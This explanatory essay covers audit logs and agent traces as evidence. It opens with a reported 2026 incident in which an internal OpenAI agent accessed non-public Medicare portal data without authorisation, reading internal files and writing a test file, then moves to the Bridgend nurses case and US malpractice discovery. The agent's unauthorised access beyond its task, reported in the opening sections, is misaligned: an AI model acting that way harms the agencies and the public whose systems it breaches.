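Services Australia is the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's universal public health insurance scheme. Its Medicare Statistics Reporting Service let the public generate reports on the use of medical services and spending on medicines. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending retrieved both public and non-public data from the service. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

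Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, around 4–5 am | The agent retrieves the data | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs | 54 |
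| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia keeps for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Staff notice the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials hear of it | 92 |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and acknowledged that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation.

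As in Ontario, the organisation whose data leaked did not discover the leak in its own logs. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The agency's server may still have logged all the requests without anyone recognising them as unusual.

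The confirmation on 15 September is also limited evidence of what the agent did. Staff can confirm a weakness by testing the current website, but they need records from the morning of 19 June to confirm how the agent used it.

### What OpenAI's logs and the agency's logs could establish

OpenAI would have the agent's side of the exchange and Services Australia the server's. Neither Information Age nor OpenAI's email lists the fields in these logs, so the comparison below assumes that each side kept reasonably full ones:

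| Question | OpenAI's logs | Services Australia's logs |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agent's task? | Yes | No |
| Did the requests come from an OpenAI agent? | Yes | Perhaps, from network addresses |
| What did the agent request? | Yes | Yes |
| What data did it receive? | Yes, if the trace includes what came back | The files and amount of data sent, perhaps not the content |
| What changed on the server? | Only what the agent did or saw | Yes, if the server logs changes to files |
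| Did anyone else exploit the weakness? | No | Perhaps |

OpenAI's email contains the kind of detail an agent trace could provide. According to the email, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI also offered to share supporting evidence. If Services Australia still had its own logs, it could check each of these claims against them. It would also have to look for other intruders, because OpenAI can only report on its own agents.

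Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on 25 September that neither side had released the agent's activity logs, so outsiders had little to check. Martin reviewed archived copies of the website and questioned whether the agent had needed to get around any barrier. Albanese had mentioned files written to an internal server, and Martin suggested that these might be chart images, which the portal had for years generated whenever a visitor requested a chart.

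This explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's description of a test file that the agent created and read back, although Albanese and OpenAI may have meant different files. A server log with each file's name, size and creation time could probably settle the question, as could the relevant few lines of the agent trace.

Third parties can sometimes hold useful records too. Martin reports that Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, analyzed public records from a website-scanning service and concluded that OpenAI's agents had been probing the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and two American websites in May and June. OpenAI replied that much of this activity overlapped with cases it was already investigating. Such records are independent of the agent's operator and the target, but they contain only the requests that passed through that service.

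### From "no evidence" to "no access"

OpenAI said in its email that its review had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records", and said the same of personal information and login credentials. Albanese was similarly careful, saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Six days later, Smalley and Greig (2026) wrote in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents "didn't access individuals' medical records".

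The last statement may well be true, but it is a stronger claim than the email made. A search of the logs supports "no access occurred" only if four conditions hold:

1. The logs cover every route by which the agent could have reached patient-level records.
2. The entries are detailed enough to distinguish such a record from, say, a table of totals.
3. The entries for the whole period survive, and nobody has altered them.
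4. The search would have found the relevant entry if there was one.

OpenAI should be able to meet the first condition for a single run, since the agent's requests pass through software that OpenAI controls. Finding every run that reached the portal is harder. The company searched billions of runs, and if it missed one in which a second agent visited the site, the trace of the first run would not show that visit.

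The second condition depends on whether OpenAI kept what the server sent back. A trace that contains only a file's name doesn't show what was in the file. A tamper-evident log would help with the third condition.

The fourth condition is hard to judge from outside. Information Age reports that OpenAI was using its own models to help review about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents, with around 7,000 dedicated processors and at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. No team of people could read that much data, so the result depends heavily on how often the models miss something. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. In late September, it expected the wider review to take months, and Kwon told the inquiry that the company would adjust its approach if it found more Australian cases.

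Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same hearing that his company had found no unauthorised interaction between its models and Australian government systems, "and we have looked". Because the company searched, this is more informative than no statement, but its value depends on which logs the company searched and how.

Services Australia may be able to answer the question without relying on anyone's access log. If it can show that the server held no patient-level records and could not reach any, then the agent can't have read any there. This is quite possible for a portal that publishes statistics. The agency would need an accurate list of what the server held in June and which other systems it could reach.

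An audit can also fail to find unauthorised access because nobody can tell which of the logged accesses the job required. In another Ontario case, a hospital told the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario that a clerk had admitted viewing patient records without authorisation, but that it could not identify any unauthorised access in its audit results. The manager of health records knew of numerous times the clerk had opened records, but when the commissioner's office asked for clarification, the hospital replied that the access may have been appropriate.

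### How much an empty search should reassure

The value of an empty search depends on how likely it was to find the access if the access had happened. Call that probability *d*, and let *p* be the probability of access before anyone searched. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of access after an empty search is:

*p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

Suppose that an investigator starts with a 10% suspicion that an agent opened patient records:

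| Chance that the search would find the access | Remaining probability of access |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 66% | 3.7% |
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

"No evidence" would accurately describe the result in every row, but the empty search reduces the suspicion by different amounts. If each of the four conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding, all four hold only 66% of the time (0.9⁴), as in the 66% row. The search then reduces the suspicion by less than two-thirds. In the first row, the search doesn't reduce it at all, because the log couldn't have recorded the access.

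To estimate *d* for its own agents, a hospital could have an agent open a fictitious patient's record in 50 runs, mix these with ordinary runs and ask the reviewers to find them. If the reviewers find 30, a later report of "no evidence" deserves little weight. If they find all 50, the true rate of misses is probably below about 6%. The test covers only the kind of access that someone thought to plant, so reviewers might still miss an agent that reached the record by an unexpected route.

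A missing entry can be stronger evidence in one log than in another log of the same task. Suppose Dr Osei's patient asks whether the refill agent opened a psychiatric note. If the EHR records every view and its log has no entry for the note, the agent almost certainly didn't open it in the EHR, though it could have read a copy cached on another server. A missing entry in the agent trace is weaker evidence, because the agent's developer decides which tool uses the trace includes.

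### What the government has reported since

On 6 October, the Australian government was still reviewing the breach, its wider IT and cyber security systems, and whether the agent's access had broken Australian law. It appears not to have published any forensic findings by early December. The documents it tabled in November mainly show who told whom about the breach and when. The public therefore still relies largely on OpenAI's account of what its own agent read.

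The delay may have made an independent check harder. For example, if the portal's server kept access logs for 60 days (a hypothetical but plausible period), the entries from 19 June would still have existed when OpenAI documented the incident on 12 August, but the server would have deleted them on 18 August, more than three weeks before the email. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had waited to understand more of the facts, and had since learned that it is better to notify people "even with partial information".

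The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome. For a hospital, it matters whether the reporting deadline falls before its shortest-lived log is deleted. If the hospital's data interface deletes entries after 30 days and a vendor reports an incident 45 days after it happened, the hospital has only the vendor's version. The hospital can keep the entries for longer, and its contract can require the vendor to report a suspected incident within days and preserve the full agent trace until the hospital has compared it with those entries.

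## Audit logs as evidence in court

Prosecutors in Wales once treated missing entries in a hospital database as proof that two nurses had invented blood sugar readings in the ward's paper notes. The database logs came from handheld meters, years before hospitals had AI agents, but the case collapsed for reasons that could also undermine an agent's logs.

### The Bridgend nurses

Claire Cahill and Jade Pugh worked on a stroke ward at the Princess of Wales Hospital in Bridgend in 2012 and 2013. A stroke can disturb a patient's diabetes control, so nurses there regularly tested blood sugar with a meter made by Abbott. According to the Cardiff Crown Court ruling in *R v Cahill; R v Pugh* (2015), the nurse wrote each reading in the paper notes, and the meter stored it until someone docked the device. The reading then went to the PrecisionWeb database and eventually to the patient's electronic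 record.

Police found readings on paper that did not match, even roughly, any in the meters or the database. Prosecutors alleged that Cahill had fabricated readings for six patients and Pugh for four, and charged them with wilful neglect. Thimbleby (2018), a computer scientist who was an expert witness for the defence, writes in *Misunderstanding IT* that the investigation drew in about 70 nurses, three of whom pleaded guilty. The police compared around 150,000 test records with the paper notes. They considered whether nurses had made innocent slips but, according to Thimbleby, never whether the computers had made errors.

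The prosecution's argument depended on every real test leaving an entry where the police looked, but many could be missing from there. Nurses were supposed to scan a staff card and then the patient's barcode, but some scanned the staff card twice because it was easier. Although the meter still gave a correct reading, the hospital's system couldn't match the test to a patient, so it diverted the result to a separate "reject" folder. Thimbleby counted about 700 double scans, involving 200 nurse IDs, a quarter of those in the database. The system also rejected uploads from a ward computer whose network address had recently changed.

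The court eventually had four sources of data, each with a gap:

| Source | Contents | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Meters the police seized | Each meter's own readings | A meter stored only about 2,000 tests, and police had missed at least two meters docked on the ward |
| First export | 131,087 records selected from PrecisionWeb | Not the whole database |
| Second export | Supposedly all of PrecisionWeb | No reject folder |
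| Reject folder | 18,546 rejected tests | Many files apparently missing |

The prosecution had disclosed the reject folder early on, but nobody recognised its importance until the jury had been sworn in. The judge adjourned so that Thimbleby and Phillip Starling, an investigator at the health care research body ECRI, could examine it together. They did not find the nurses' missing readings. But the folder had long periods with no rejected tests and short bursts with very many, and its file names suggested deletions. Both experts agreed that it had lost significant amounts of data.

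An Abbott support specialist, Nick Reece, had worked on the database in 2013, when it ran on an underpowered server that needed regular rebooting. He put some rejected tests back into the main database and then prepared an export. He didn't know about any investigation, kept no notes, and couldn't remember which staff IDs he had searched for. Thimbleby writes that Abbott's engineer deleted the data, but the ruling does not conclude this. Defence counsel argued that nobody could tell whether the missing files had been deleted or merged into the main database. This mattered because the police search would have covered any merged files.

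Judge Crowther excluded the database evidence as more prejudicial than probative. A missing entry could mean a reading had never been uploaded or the system had rejected it, and the jury had no way to tell which. The prosecution then offered no evidence, and the trial ended on 14 October 2015. The police work had taken three years, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *Computers make mistakes lose data and mangle things*.

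The ruling did not establish that the nurses had done the tests. Both experts thought the meters themselves were probably reliable, and the judge allowed the prosecution to continue with the meter data alone, but it chose not to.

The hospital later used the same database against one nurse in a disciplinary hearing, arguing that the standard of proof was lower there. Thimbleby objected, I think rightly. A lower standard can make up for weak evidence, but nobody could say how weak this evidence was because nobody knew how often genuine tests went missing. A hospital would make the same mistake if it accused Dr Osei of ignoring a kidney result because the EHR's log had no record of the result being opened, when the approval screen had displayed it automatically.

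### How malpractice litigants use the logs

In the United States, patients' lawyers obtain audit logs through discovery, the stage before trial when each side can demand evidence from the other. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes several examples. In *Gilbert v. Highland Hospital*, the plaintiff wanted to know whether the senior emergency doctor had reviewed a patient's records before the patient went home. In *Miller v. Sauberman*, chart entries from the same day conflicted about whether the patient had pressure ulcers. The judge ordered the hospital to produce data showing whether anyone had altered the record, although the hospital estimated that this would cost $250,000.

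In *Vargas v. Lee*, a patient developed gangrene after foot surgery and needed an amputation. The court ordered the hospital to hand over the patient's audit log for the period right after the operation, because it could show when staff had provided care and whether the notes were complete and unaltered. The patient won the case, but it is unclear how much the log helped.

The timing of a note can support either side. If a doctor wrote it three hours after an emergency, the defence can argue that the doctor was busy treating the patient, while the patient's lawyer can argue that the doctor was working out how to avoid blame.

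In a recent Illinois case, Marva Burnette alleges that surgeons at Loyola University Medical Center operated on her upper back in May 2021, when she had come for surgery on her lower back. Loyola gave her lawyers a log in five spreadsheets, covering March 2021 to January 2022. Her technical consultant, Lee Neubecker, noticed that the log lacked at least four standard fields and had only a handful of the event types common in Epic's logs. He concluded that someone had filtered it. He also wanted entries up to the day Loyola produced the records, because anyone with access could have changed the records in the meantime.

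Loyola called the accusation of filtering "simply untrue" but filed no statement from its IT staff. The trial judge ordered an inspection in which Loyola's staff would extract the log while Neubecker supervised. In *Burnette v. Nockels* (2025), the Appellate Court of Illinois upheld the order. The court found a genuine concern that the log was incomplete, but it did not find that Loyola had hidden anything. A sworn explanation of the missing fields from Loyola's IT staff might have changed the result.

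### What *Prieto v. Rush* decided

In *Prieto v. Rush University Medical Center*, Angela Prieto sued the Chicago hospital in 2018 over her son's brain injuries at birth, and the two sides spent years arguing over the history of changes to her record. In January 2022, the trial judge concluded that Rush had failed to produce that history and entered judgment against the hospital on liability, leaving only the damages to be decided. The case did not decide whether patients have a right to see audit logs.

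Lawyers cited that order as an authority on audit trails, for example in OTLA Trial Lawyer (2023). But in May 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court directed the judge to vacate it, so it no longer has legal effect. The judge instead held Rush in "friendly" contempt with a $50 penalty, which let the hospital appeal.

Rush won the appeal in *Meherg v. Rush University Medical Center* (2025). The Appellate Court of Illinois found that Rush had already handed over the history of changes in 2019, because its printout of the chart contained every version of each edited entry, with the author and time. For example, the note on the caesarean section had three versions: a junior doctor's unsigned dictation, the same doctor's signed version with two added details, and the surgeon's version with two formatting errors corrected.

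Prieto's lawyers wanted a log of the exact words each person had added or removed. The court found no evidence that Rush's system could produce one. The hospital's head of clinical information systems said that later versions of Epic's software could track such changes, but not for records created in older versions. The court also held that federal rules didn't require a word-for-word log, since keeping the text from before and after each change was enough.

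The court found that Rush had wrongly withheld records from a second system, made by Cerner, although this did not justify the contempt finding. It expressed no view on whether the 2022 sanction had been deserved. The decision is generally not binding precedent.

The *Burnette* court, which did publish its opinion, also avoided the question of patients' rights. It held that the rules of discovery determine what a litigant can get, regardless of what HIPAA's right of access covers. In Illinois, a patient who sues can therefore obtain a relevant log, but a patient who only asks the hospital for it might not get it.

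### What a court asks of a machine log

A court generally needs to know whether a log is authentic and complete and what its entries mean, and it needs someone who knows the system to explain it. The formal standard for authenticity is fairly low. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, a party needs enough evidence to support a finding that the log is what the party says it is.

One way to meet this requirement is to show that a process or system "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines 19 federal opinions from January 2020 to April 2026 that discuss this method. Only two of the parties offering evidence had used it, while 13 of the opinions mentioned testimony from a witness with knowledge. Certificates can sometimes replace a live witness, but a court in Mississippi rejected them for a UPS truck's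 location data because they did not address the system's accuracy.

Authenticity is harder to establish if an AI vendor holds the agent trace, because the hospital receives only a copy that the vendor has exported. In the Bridgend case, police digitally signed their copy of the data after someone had manually exported it to a USB stick, so the signature could not reveal changes made before the signing. A hash would have the same limitation if the vendor computed it only when a lawyer asked for the trace. The patient may also be suing the vendor, which would then have an interest in what the trace contains.

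Gaps would also be harder to spot in an agent trace. Neubecker could tell that Loyola's log looked incomplete because he knew what Epic's logs usually contain. Agent traces have no settled format, and many omit prompts and outputs by default, so an expert might not be able to distinguish a filtered trace from one that was never complete. Agent software may also send failed calls and blocked actions to a separate error log, similar to the reject folder, and a lawyer who doesn't know about that log won't ask for it.

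Even a complete log is easy to misread. The glucose test in *Prieto* took three hours, and staff added each measurement as it came in. The trial judge saw "Edited Result" beside the test and mistakenly thought Rush was withholding the original result. In an agent trace, "approved" could mean that Dr Osei clicked a button or that an automatic check let the step through. Three attempts to save an order could be three orders, or one order and two retries. Developers may change such labels between releases, so lawyers would need the documentation for the version that was running at 9:14.

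Finding someone to explain the log may be the hardest part. Rush's staff could explain its EHR under oath, but Reece could not tell the court in Cardiff how Abbott's software decided which tests to reject. For the refill, the hospital's IT director could probably explain the EHR's log but not the agent trace. The vendor's engineer could explain the trace but perhaps not the model, which may come from a third company. A hospital's contract can at least require the vendor to supply a knowledgeable witness.

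Inspecting the live system would also be less useful than at Rush, where staff could still open the 2014 notes in 2020. By the time a malpractice case reaches an inspection, the model's provider may have withdrawn the version that drafted the order.

### A stalled rule on AI evidence

The federal judiciary has drafted Rule 707 to govern AI evidence. The version revised in May 2026 would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to AI output that a party offers without an expert. It would ordinarily require the party to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. The Texas Law Review essay gives December 2029 as the earliest date the rule could take effect. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommends no action for now. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports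 that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would not cover most of an agent trace. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) explains that the rule covers only output that amounts to an expert opinion. An entry stating that the agent opened a lab result at 9:14:05 would probably not qualify. The agent's written claim that the dose was appropriate might qualify if someone offered it as proof that the dose was right.

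According to Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin thinks no existing rule squarely stops a non-expert witness from telling a jury what ChatGPT concluded. In a hospital case, a manager could paste the audit log into a chatbot and testify that the output named a particular doctor as being at fault.

### Whether to keep prompts, drafts and confidence scores

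Besides the signed order, the refill may leave behind prompts, a draft and perhaps a confidence score. The law sets few minimum retention periods for this material, so hospitals have to decide how long to keep it.

James Flynn, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, which advises health systems, cautioned that keeping too much creates its own legal risk in litigation, and that "excess AI artifacts" make the account in the clinical note less clear. His colleague Alaap Shah would put only clinician-reviewed content in the medical record, handle drafts under a retention policy, and keep logs and confidence scores in separate technical files. Both lawyers were speaking to Healthcare IT News, and the firm summarises their comments.

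The worry about exposure is reasonable. If the agent gave its metformin draft a confidence score of 62% but the screen never displayed it, the patient's lawyer could still present the score to a jury as a warning that Dr Osei had ignored. A discarded draft with a dangerous dose would also look bad, even if Dr Osei had caught the mistake.

Deleted material can't be used to clear anyone. Dr Osei could prove the correction only if the hospital had kept the faulty draft. In the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit, the original draft could show whether the software or the clinician wrote the disputed consent statement. A complete reject folder in Bridgend might have cleared the nurses before they were charged, though it might also have strengthened the case against them.

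Anaesthetists had a similar debate when computers began to record patients' vital signs automatically. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* recounts that handwritten charts often had unrealistically smooth lines. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation feared that lawyers would blame bad outcomes on the normal variation in the automatic charts. Around the same time, it argued that an unbiased record made during the operation could help doctors refute claims of negligence. The review concludes that more information is generally better in court, although it may reveal real negligence.

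Moving the AI material out of the chart makes the chart easier to read, but a court may still order its disclosure. In another Illinois case, a hospital argued that peer-review confidentiality protected an audit trail. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS reports that the court disagreed because the hospital had generated the trail in the ordinary course of business. The August 2026 ruling in *Raphael v. Mantei* favoured the clinic, but it concerned audio, not prompts or an agent trace. If other courts follow *Burnette*, a patient with no general right to such material could still demand it in a lawsuit.

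A hospital also may not learn of a claim until the material no longer exists. Prieto's lawyers asked for the audit logs almost five years after the birth. Once a hospital expects a lawsuit, it generally has to preserve relevant evidence, and a court may punish it for deleting it.

Hospitals have much stronger reasons to keep drafts and model inputs than confidence scores that nobody saw. A hospital could store the drafts and inputs, along with a record of what the screen displayed, outside the chart for the few years in which most patients can sue. If nobody uses the confidence scores, the hospital could ask the vendor to stop generating them, which would be easier to defend than deleting them later.
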